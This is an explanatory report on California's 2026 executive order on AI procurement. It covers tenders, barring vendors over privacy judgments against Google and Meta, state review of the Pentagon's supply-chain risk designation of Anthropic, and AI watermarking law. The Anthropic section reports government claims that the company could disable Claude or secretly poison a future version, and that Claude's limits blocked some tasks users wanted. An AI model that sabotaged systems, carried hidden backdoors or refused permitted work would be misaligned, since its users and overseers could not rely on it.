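Law firms had expected more. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) advised contractors to expect AI certifications as "a standard feature of state procurements". That may still happen, but it was the firm's prediction and is not a current rule.

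### Did new standards set off a rush of tenders?

NationGraph (2026), which tracks government tenders, reported in effect that the prediction had come true. It counted nine AI-related requests for proposals in California in the 30 days to August 27, 2026, compared with an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year. It attributed the rise to the July 28 deadline, saying that agencies had held back purchases until the new rules arrived and then "had what they needed to move". It also wrote that DGS and CDT had set certification standards and that vendors unable to meet them would be ineligible for California contracts.

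NationGraph cites no document containing those standards. It also wrongly says the order directs the departments to publish certification requirements. Newsom directed them to send him recommendations.

The buyers also fit the explanation badly. NationGraph names four: the Alameda housing authority, the Los Angeles building department, the Los Angeles County sanitation districts and the San Diego police. All are local bodies, which Newsom's order does not direct. Los Angeles wants an AI assistant for checking permits, much like the one in the example above, but it did not have to wait for DGS or CDT before inviting bids. NationGraph quotes no local tender that follows state standards and names no agency that postponed a purchase.

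The increase may well be real, since nine tenders is a lot for a month that usually brings about three. But NationGraph also counted 17 tenders in July 2025, eight months before Newsom signed the order, and attributed most of that peak to educational institutions and a large project at the state teachers' pension fund. Its 12-month average appears to leave that month out, which makes the latest figure look more unusual than it was. Both peaks came shortly after July 1, when the state and most of its local governments begin a new budget year, so new funding explains the increase at least as well as the new rules do. The latest rise also began in the last week of July, which counts against NationGraph's explanation because an agency usually needs more than a few days to write a request for proposals.

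The order does not call for a vendor certification registry or set a schedule for one, although NationGraph advises readers to watch whether CDT publishes its "vendor certification registry on schedule".

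## Which companies could be barred from state contracts?

The third directive relies on court rulings, whereas a vendor certification would rely on a company's account of itself. GovOps had to recommend any reforms needed to keep state entities from contracting with those "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties", according to the text released by the California Governor's Office. Newsom's examples are freedom of speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination and surveillance.

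The directive does not mention AI, so a company could lose the chance to sell the state a chatbot because of something it did years earlier with an advertising tool.

### How California excludes a bidder now

A department can reject a company's bid for a single contract if it decides the company is not a "responsible" bidder. DGS's *Determining Responsive Bid and Responsible Bidder* defines a responsible bidder as one that has the experience, facilities, reputation and financial resources for the job and can fully perform the contract. The department could argue that a privacy verdict damages a company's reputation, but the rest of the definition concerns the ability to do the work, and a company that loses a privacy lawsuit can usually still provide a service such as a chatbot.

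The test for public works, such as roads and buildings, is broader. Those bidders must also have shown "the attribute of trustworthiness", according to Public Contract Code section 1103, as quoted in *Administrative Fees on State Contracts*, a guide from NASPO, the association of state purchasing officials. GovOps could have recommended the same test for technology.

A rejected bidder gets little warning. In a formal purchase of goods other than information technology, the department must notify the low bidder 24 hours before awarding the contract to someone else and record why it recommends rejecting the lower bid. In an informal purchase, it only has to record its reasons in the file.

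Suspension lasts longer and requires more process. Under Public Contract Code section 10285.1, a state agency may suspend a company from its public works and services contracts for up to three years if the company, or one of its officers or responsible managers, is convicted of fraud, bribery, collusion, conspiracy or an antitrust violation connected with a public works contract. A civil verdict for spying on app users would not be grounds for suspension. Before suspending a company, the agency must give reasonable notice and hold a hearing. Section 10285.2 also requires it to consider whether the company cooperated with prosecutors and agreed to repay the public body it harmed.

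Other statutes make companies ineligible for particular kinds of misconduct, mostly lying to the state:

- If DGS determines that a company falsely certified its compliance with the Darfur Contracting Act, Public Contract Code section 10479 bars the company from bidding for at least three years. The company also owes $250,000 or twice the value of the contract, whichever is greater.
- DGS must suspend a company for three to ten years if it wins a contract by abusing the small-business program, under a provision that FindLaw reproduces.
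- Government Code section 4535.1 sets a shorter period, six to 36 months, for companies that wrongly obtain a preference meant for distressed areas. They have a right to a public hearing and five days' notice.

The closest model for Newsom's idea is Public Contract Code section 10490, which covers companies that violate a federal rule on reporting their use of minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and nearby countries. If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has established the violation through a "final judgment or settlement", the company cannot bid on state contracts for goods or services related to the products that brought it under the rule, including information technology. The ban ends when the company corrects its filing, or after three years at most. Like Newsom's proposal, the statute relies on someone else's finding, but it specifies which findings count, which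 products the ban covers and how a company can end the ban.

### What needs a new law

Newsom could change some of these rules himself, because an executive order, like a statute, can supersede DGS's *State Contracting Manual*. He could have DGS ask bidders to list court judgments against them, or tell purchasing staff how to weigh a privacy judgment when they consider a bidder's reputation.

A fixed period of ineligibility would almost certainly need a statute. The Legislature has specified the grounds for suspension, and a governor cannot add to a statute by executive order. Newsom might try to get the same result by telling every department to treat certain companies as not responsible. But a company that lost several contracts this way could argue that the state had suspended it without the hearing that suspension requires. The US Supreme Court's *Gould* decision also limits how far the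 Legislature can go in excluding lawbreakers from state purchasing.

### Google and the tracking switch

In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for violating the privacy of almost 100 million users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025). The users in *Rodriguez v. Google* had turned off a setting that was supposed to stop Google from collecting data about their activity in other companies' apps, but Google kept collecting it.

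The jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and intrusion upon seclusion. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) explains that both claims required jurors to find Google's conduct highly offensive. But the jury cleared Google under a California computer data law and found that the plaintiffs had not proved "malice, oppression or fraud", MLex reported.

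In January 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to make Google give up another $2.36 billion in alleged profits or stop certain data practices, according to Reuters' *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). In August he left the verdict in place, denying the plaintiffs a new trial and rejecting Google's motion for judgment in its favor. Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

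A jury found that Google unlawfully invaded people's privacy, which is clearly the kind of violation the directive covers. Whether the verdict counts as a judicial determination yet depends on how the state treats appeals. Barring Google from state contracts would also go further than the trial judge, who declined to order the company to change its practices.

### Meta and the period tracker

The case against Meta involved Flo, an app that women use to track their periods and pregnancies. Meta supplied Flo with a software development kit, ready-made code that developers build into their apps. The app recorded users' answers about menstruation and pregnancy, and the kit sent that information to Meta.

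On August 1, 2025, after about three hours of deliberation, a jury unanimously found that Meta had violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act by eavesdropping on or recording these communications without consent. In the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to overturn the verdict, writing that nothing in the evidence justified doing so.

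Damages were still undecided a year after the verdict, when Dinzeo and Swift (2026), in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*, described the bill as a potential one. The plaintiffs' lawyer had told Donato that there could be about 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). If California required a final judgment, Meta could apparently have kept bidding throughout that year. If a verdict were enough, this one would count, because secretly recording intimate information is plainly unlawful surveillance.

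Meta was the only defendant left when the jury decided. Google and the analytics firm Flurry had settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. The three settlements total $59.5 million, and Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that Judge Donato said he would approve them. A rule based on verdicts would bar Meta from bidding but not Flo, which had promised its users confidentiality and put Meta's code in its app. Flo would not necessarily have lost, though. Donato had told the plaintiffs that one of their claims against Flo seemed to have "an insurmountable problem".

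### Settlements, fines and appeals

Newsom did not define "judicially determined". On an ordinary reading, it would apply to the main possible outcomes of a privacy dispute as follows.

| Outcome | What the court has decided | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | In a class action, whether the terms are fair to the people affected | Probably not |
| Consent decree | To make the agreed terms a court order, usually without finding a violation | Probably not, unless a court later finds that the company broke the law as well as the decree |
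| Regulator's fine | Nothing, unless the company challenges the fine in court | Not unless a court upholds the finding behind it |
| Verdict under appeal | That the company broke the law, though a higher court may disagree | Unclear |
| Final judgment after any appeal | That the company broke the law | Yes |

Companies that settle usually deny wrongdoing. Digital Health's *Meta found liable for using period-tracking data from Flo Health* (2025) quotes Flo's statement that its settlement "includes no admission of wrongdoing". Flo had also settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reports that Flo agreed to tell customers about the earlier data sharing and to get their permission before sharing health information again. The agreement imposed these duties without a court finding that Flo had broken the law.

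Even an appeals court's ruling may not establish whether a company broke the law. The Ninth Circuit upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's use of location data, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports. The judges were deciding whether the money could go to lawyers and outside organizations instead of individual users, not whether Google had violated anyone's privacy.

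A judgment can also leave doubt about the kind of wrong involved. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about how it handled their data. The judge called the deception intentional, and Meta said it expected to win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The jury applied consumer protection law, so California would have to decide whether a company that lies about privacy has "undermined" it. It probably has, since people who believe they control their data have less reason to protect it, but Meta's lawyers would surely dispute this.

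### Should exclusion depend on a court?

The best reason to wait for a court is fairness to the company. Purchasing staff are not equipped to decide whether a tracking tool is highly offensive or whether users consented to it. A trial lets the company see the evidence, question witnesses and appeal. It also gives every department the same finding to work from.

The requirement would also restrain politicians. "Freedom of speech" is broad enough that a governor could accuse almost any large platform of undermining it, either by removing posts or by leaving them up. If an accusation were enough to exclude a company, a governor could punish companies he disliked. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns of conflict with federal policy if GovOps finds that a company has violated anti-discrimination protections. But the directive leaves that finding to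 the courts, which makes such a conflict less likely but still possible.

A company should still get a hearing before the state excludes it. The court will have decided only whether the company broke a particular law, not whether it is fit to supply software to a benefits office. The company may since have stopped the practice, compensated the victims or replaced the managers responsible.

The main weakness of a court-based rule is that so many disputes end in settlements. People had been suing Google over privacy for years before *Rodriguez*, which MLex called the first major jury privacy trial against the company. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* recounts that a settlement over Chrome's Incognito mode led Google to delete data and change internal policies. Under a court-based rule, that settlement would not have affected Google's eligibility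 for state contracts. A rule that counted only verdicts would give companies another reason to settle. Wealthy companies could pay to settle, while a smaller one that believed it was innocent would risk its state business by going to trial.

Court findings also come years after the conduct. The Flo case concerned data from November 2016 to February 2019, and the jury's verdict came more than six years later. Many generative AI products are too new to have gone through a similar process. For some years, then, the rule would mostly apply to older internet companies for older conduct, and would do little about a new AI developer whose tools help someone conduct unlawful surveillance today.

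A strict rule could also deprive the state of good products from firms that have done nothing wrong. Google sells cloud computing and AI models to governments, and other vendors build products on them. Section 10285.1 covers subcontractors "at any tier", so a privacy rule with similar wording might exclude a small firm whose permit assistant runs on a barred company's model.

The words "as applicable" in the directive leave room for a milder rule. The most sensible version would probably follow the minerals law in limiting the ban to related products and ending it when the company fixes the problem. Unlike that law, it would count only final judgments, not settlements. The state could still require bidders to disclose verdicts under appeal and large settlements, so that purchasing staff could ask about them. Under such a rule, a final judgment in *Rodriguez* might keep the state from buying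 Google's app analytics but not its office software. That would be a weak punishment for a company of Google's size, but it would protect Californians from the product that caused the harm, which is easier to justify as a purpose of purchasing rules than punishment is.

### What became of the recommendations

The law firm Baker Botts advised AI vendors to audit their products and practices, particularly for surveillance, discrimination and speech-related problems, because an adverse court finding could lead to suspension. DLA Piper, another law firm, saw the directive as a sign of closer scrutiny of contractors' records.

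As of early December 2026, GovOps is not known to have published its recommendations, though it may have delivered them privately. California is also not known to have excluded Google, Meta or any other company under this directive. If GovOps recommended a mandatory ban, a legislator would need to introduce it as a bill, which would make the proposal public before it could take effect.

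## Why will California review federal supply-chain risk designations?

The second directive protects companies that the federal government has excluded, so that state agencies can keep buying from them. Newsom signed the order four weeks after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk. The law firm Akin Gump describes the order as a direct response to recent federal measures on AI, and notes that the Pentagon had never applied this label to an American company before.

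### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

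In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a term it soon wanted in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

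Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, objected to a supplier holding a "veto" over military operations. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

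The Pentagon's written reasons were four pages long. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations, had questioned Claude's use in one operation, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He later said the "approval role" referred to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the two limits.

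Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version of Claude that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned".

A military can reasonably worry that a supplier's scruples will leave it without a tool it needs. That worry is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to make easy, but a much weaker reason to think the supplier will commit sabotage.

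### Two statutes and two outcomes

Hegseth relied on two federal laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. One of the laws, Section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

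| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon used it for | To keep Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems | To keep Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation during the case | April 8: the court refused to suspend the exclusion |
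| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known step | Press reports expected the government to appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending in late November |

Lin's March injunction also covered Trump's instruction to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary lawful means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

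Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read the law as covering covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code, and held that it did not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

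Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he had considered, but the record contained only a standard sentence saying that none was available. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was conducting the contract talks. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. She took this message as further evidence that the security reasons were a pretext.

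On the constitutional claims, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving the company a chance to respond. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

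The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks would apply to any large AI model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

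Katsas wrote the September decision, No. 26-1049, and Rao joined it. The case depended largely on the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 4713, which lists sabotage, the malicious introduction of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, and ends with the words "or otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that in the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a system could mean simply to arrange or control it skillfully, and to "deny" its use could mean to decline to allow it. On that reading, neither word required a bad motive, and the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

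On that reading, Anthropic's restrictions were enough. The majority noted that the company builds limits into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted (Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had treated similar evidence as trivial. The episode she discussed involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem after learning of it.

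Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" from the surrounding words and the law's history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. According to CCIA, she warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a certain manipulator.

Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, although Katsas has a point that a system that refuses a lawful order fails the military whatever its maker's motive. A saboteur depends on the buyer not knowing about the defect, whereas Anthropic disclosed its limits before the Pentagon signed. Restrictions on use are also common in software licenses, so the majority's definition lets the Pentagon threaten a severe penalty in an ordinary negotiation.

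The two rulings are partly compatible because they concern different statutes, and "subvert" in one implies more ill will than "manipulate" in the other. But they conflict on the constitutional questions. Lin found that Anthropic had faced retaliation for its speech and had lacked notice. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

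On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20, and the exclusion under section 4713 stands until the court acts.

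### Does California's review cover Anthropic?

Newsom told the state CISO to review "any new designations" of companies as supply-chain risks. Hegseth had designated Anthropic 27 days before the order, so on the plainest reading the review does not cover Anthropic's designation. Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) read the order this way, reporting that California would make its own decision "the next time" the federal government labels a business a supply-chain risk.

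"New" could also mean "recent", since the Anthropic dispute plainly prompted the directive. The law firm Alston & Bird presents the directive as following from the Pentagon's action but does not claim that the CISO must review that action. The narrower reading seems better, because if Newsom had wanted a review of a designation that was already well known, he could have named it and set a date, as he did for most of the order's other tasks.

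But the CISO could perhaps treat a later federal decision to keep the exclusion as a new designation. On June 4, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the exclusion, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion remained in place. The case for finding a new designation would be clearer if Anthropic won its rehearing and the Pentagon then designated it again with better documentation.

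The outcome of California's review seems to matter little for Anthropic itself. The state made an agreement with the company in June 2026, while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force, so it evidently did not regard the supply-chain risk designation as an obstacle.

The directive also applies beyond the dispute that prompted it. It covers "companies", whether or not they make AI and wherever they are based, so the CISO would also have to review a finding against a foreign maker of cameras or routers. But it does not specify which federal laws a designation can fall under. For example, the Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies". A company on that list has not literally received a supply-chain risk designation, though the CISO could consider its case under the optional review of other federal procurement changes, which leads only to recommendations.

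### What would make a designation improper?

The text released by the California Governor's Office does not define "improper". The CISO could apply at least three tests, which can give different answers.

The first question is whether the designation is lawful. This would have been hard to answer in September 2026, when one federal court had held that Hegseth could not use section 3252 against Anthropic and another had just held, on much the same facts, that he could use section 4713. A security officer is poorly placed to choose between the two rulings. Waiting for the appeals to end would avoid the problem but leave departments without guidance for a year or more, when they would need it most.

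Alternatively, the CISO could ask whether the evidence supports the federal finding. This is closer to a security office's usual work, and the office could often spot a weak technical case. In Anthropic's case, an expert could have asked how the company could reach a model running on the Pentagon's own systems. Lin found nothing in the government's record that explained this.

California would benefit most from testing whether a product endangers the state's own systems. The Pentagon objected that Claude's maker would not permit certain kinds of surveillance and killing, which a department that wants help answering questions about unemployment benefits does not need. But the directive calls for a review of the designation rather than the product, which could lead to bad decisions. For example, an agency might break its own procedures in designating a company whose software does leak data.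 The D.C. Circuit has found procedural errors in designations before and left the designations in force while the government reconsidered. If the CISO called such a designation improper, DGS and CDT would have to make it easy to buy the leaking software.

Conversely, the Pentagon might properly exclude a product for reasons that matter only in war. The CISO would have no ground for calling that designation improper, so the directive would produce no guidance, even though departments might need reassurance that they could still buy the product.

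A sensible CISO would therefore judge separately whether the federal government had given a sound reason and whether that reason applied to California. Newsom's wording allows this but does not require it.

The directive does not ban purchases from a company if the CISO finds its designation proper. Departments could still buy from the company under the ordinary rules, though few purchasing officers would want to after such a finding.

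### Can a state official judge a national security finding?

Federal officials may base a designation on intelligence they will not show California. Section 3252 sometimes lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. For instance, a finding that a foreign government had planted a flaw in a company's chips might depend on an intercepted message or a human source. Unless the CISO had a federal security clearance and the agency chose to share its evidence, the review would have to rely on public information, the company's account and any tests the state could run.

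Tests might find a flaw, but they could not prove that none existed. A company's assurance that it had not helped a foreign spy agency would be even weaker evidence. In a case like that, the CISO should hesitate to call the designation improper, even if the public explanation seemed weak.

The Anthropic case was unusual because the government filed its entire record publicly, but the timing would still have been a problem for a state review. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the letter announcing the exclusion on March 4 but did not receive the underlying determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. A state official who began a review in the first week of March would have had Hegseth's social media post and press reports, but no technical explanation.

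By the end, the dispute was less about technology than about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic and whether Hegseth had acted out of spite. Lin examined emails and sworn statements to decide both questions. The CISO cannot compel federal officials to testify and has no special skill in judging their motives.

The review also poses a political difficulty, because the governor can dismiss the CISO at will and Newsom was in an open dispute with the Trump administration over AI. If the CISO found a designation improper, federal officials would say that the governor had chosen the answer in advance. A published explanation would be the best defense, particularly one that separated the technical evidence from the legal arguments.

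Newsom did not require one, or tell the CISO to hear from the company. It is unclear whether Vitaliy Panych or his successor, Mike Marshall, has carried out a review under the directive. A finding of "improper" would be hard to keep private, because DGS and CDT would have to send their guidance to purchasing staff across the state government.

### What a federal designation binds

Neither of Hegseth's designations restricted what a state could buy with its own money, so for most purchases California would have no federal restriction to override. Morgan Lewis's statement that the state might in some circumstances buy from a company "notwithstanding federal restrictions" suggests otherwise.

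Section 3252 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. Lin noted that it does not authorize the defense secretary to exclude a company from other federal agencies, let alone from state governments. The exclusion under section 4713 applies to the Pentagon and its contractors when they use Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Trump's instruction was broader, but he addressed it to federal agencies.

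Hegseth's post of February 27 came closest to applying to California. He forbade any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban might have covered a state university that had a Pentagon research contract and also used Claude to help students. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban and stopped defending it.

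A designation can still deter buyers it does not bind. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it. One of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. State purchasing officers could react the same way. A department might reject a bid because the supplier's reputation had suffered, or an information security officer might raise a tool's risk rating because of the designation.

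State guidance would help most here. DGS and CDT could tell departments that the designation alone is no reason to reject a bid or demand extra paperwork. They could also offer a ready-made statewide contract. But the directive's promise that agencies can "easily procure" from the company cannot exempt the company from competitive bidding or the state's usual GenAI risk assessment, which would also apply to its rivals. At most, the guidance could put the company back on an equal footing with them.

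### A contractor with two customers

Suppose a software firm uses Claude in two products, one that tracks spare parts for the Pentagon and one that sorts scanned permit files for a California department. While the exclusion stands, the firm must remove Claude from the Pentagon's product. The order to remove Anthropic's technology applies to all contracts with defense companies, including future ones. The firm can keep using Claude for the permit files, since the federal government has conceded that it cannot forbid contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

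The boundary is harder to draw inside the firm. Its engineers may have used Claude to write a search tool that runs in both products. The finished tool works without Claude, but the Pentagon might regard the code as tainted. Trade associations told Lin that contractors faced this problem with "no clear guidance". The Pentagon's rules under section 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract, but that exemption may not apply to an exclusion under section 4713.

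The firm could keep two teams and two sets of tools, but for a small company, dropping Claude altogether would often be cheaper. The firm might also worry about its next bid, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and, as Lin observed, could enforce a ban by quietly declining to hire those that ignored it.

California could do little about this. If the CISO found the designation improper, DGS and CDT could tell the department to accept products built on Claude, but they could not make the firm offer them. The directive also refers only to buying "from that company", so guidance that followed this wording closely would cover purchases from Anthropic but not from the many firms that build on its models.

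### A state project with federal money

Suppose a state department wants to use Claude on a website where people apply for disaster aid, and a federal grant is covering most of the cost. The Pentagon's designations would not apply, because the Pentagon is not buying anything. The department's obligations would depend on the terms of the grant.

A federal agency could try to write a ban into those terms. Federal grant rules already forbid recipients to spend the money on certain telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, took a somewhat similar step in the Anthropic dispute. After Trump's instruction, it told its teams to pause any work it was funding that used Anthropic's AI. A ban that merely repeated Trump's instruction would now be hard to defend, because Lin held that the Energy Department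 and several other agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out.

If the grant did contain a valid ban, a CISO finding would not exempt the state. The department could choose another model, pay for the Claude-based part of the website with state money if the terms allowed that, or turn down the grant. If it used Claude in violation of the ban, the federal agency might refuse to cover the cost.

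If the grant did not mention the company, the department could follow California's own rules. The department would still be wise to get the federal agency's written agreement before signing the contract, because a dispute after the website was built could leave the state with the whole bill. Guidance from DGS and CDT should warn about this, since a purchasing officer told to buy "easily" from a designated company might not check where the money came from.

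If the Pentagon contracted with a state university to build software, the university would be a defense contractor for that work, and the exclusion of Claude would apply to it as it would to a private firm.

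## How should state agencies watermark AI images and video?

The fifth directive asks CDT for guidance on how departments should "appropriately watermark" their images and video that are "AI-generated or significantly manipulated". It doesn't cover text or audio, so the guidance would not require a mark on a state radio spot with a cloned voice or a press release drafted by a chatbot. However, a separate law requires departments to disclose GenAI when they use it to communicate with people about services.

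The order instructs CDT to advise agencies on watermarking, and a department that ignored the advice would break no rule. CDT could make watermarking compulsory by adding it to the State Administrative Manual, where it put its other GenAI rules, but Newsom did not ask for that. The American Bazaar was therefore wrong to write that agencies "will have to watermark" AI images and videos, as was Hoodline (2026) to report that the order instructs them to do so. The statutes behind the directive concern the marks that AI developers must put in what their products make, though Hoodline described them as laws on deepfakes and digital likenesses.

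### No sign of the guidance

As of early December 2026, the California Department of Technology (CDT) is not known to have published the guidance. CDT normally announces new technology policy in numbered letters. In late June, a month before the deadline, the newest letter listed on its *Technology Letters* page was from February and covered reporting security incidents.

CDT may have sent the guidance to departments another way, such as by email. But it would be harder to keep private than the recommendations to the governor on certifications and contractor responsibility, because press officers, web editors and video staff across state government would all need it.

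If CDT met the deadline, its guidance is probably out of date. The order requires the guidance to be consistent with sections 22757.2 and 22757.3 of the Business and Professions Code, both of which the Legislature rewrote two months after the deadline.

### The law that the guidance must follow

Those sections are the core of the AI Transparency Act. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amending law known as AB 853, moved the date to August 2, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026) explains that the delay put California on the same schedule as the European Union's rules on marking AI content. The sections Newsom cited were therefore not yet in force when he signed his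 order in March.

They applied in their original form for less than two months, until SB 1000 became law and took effect on September 30. The table compares the two versions. The earlier version is drawn from Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), and the later one from the enacted bill, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026).

| | From August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
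|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Producers of GenAI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Producers of any GenAI system that is publicly accessible in California |
| Checking tool | A free "AI detection tool" for the company's own output | A free "disclosure verification tool", which another company may provide |
| Manifest disclosure (a label people can see) | The company must offer users the option | No requirement |
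| Latent disclosure (a hidden, machine-readable label) | Required in AI-generated images, video and audio | Also required in content the system alters, apart from minor modifications |
| Licensee that disables the hidden label | The company must revoke the license within 96 hours of finding out | The company must end the license or send a notice of noncompliance within 72 hours |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | The same, and $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology |

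The hidden label must convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. SB 1000 added a requirement that it also convey whether the system created or altered the content. The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". These requirements apply only as far as technically feasible. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for penalties.

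These duties fall on whoever produces an image generator, not on a department that types a prompt into it. The Act covers only "publicly accessible" systems, so a company might argue that a version it sells only to government offices need not mark its output. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked for an explicit exemption for business customers. The final bill doesn't contain one, but it remains unclear whether the Act covers private systems. CDT's guidance could address this by telling departments to check that a tool marks its output before they use it for public images.

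### Why the visible label disappeared

Senator Josh Becker wrote both the original Act and SB 1000. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), he argued against the visible label because it encourages people to trust content without a label and distrust content with one, and neither inference is necessarily right. The Legislature added in its findings that visible and hidden labels can conflict, which damages trust in both.

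The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise supported the bill, objected that visible labels are "the most accessible way" for a consumer to see quickly where content came from. A hidden label helps only someone who suspects a picture, knows that a checking tool exists and uses it.

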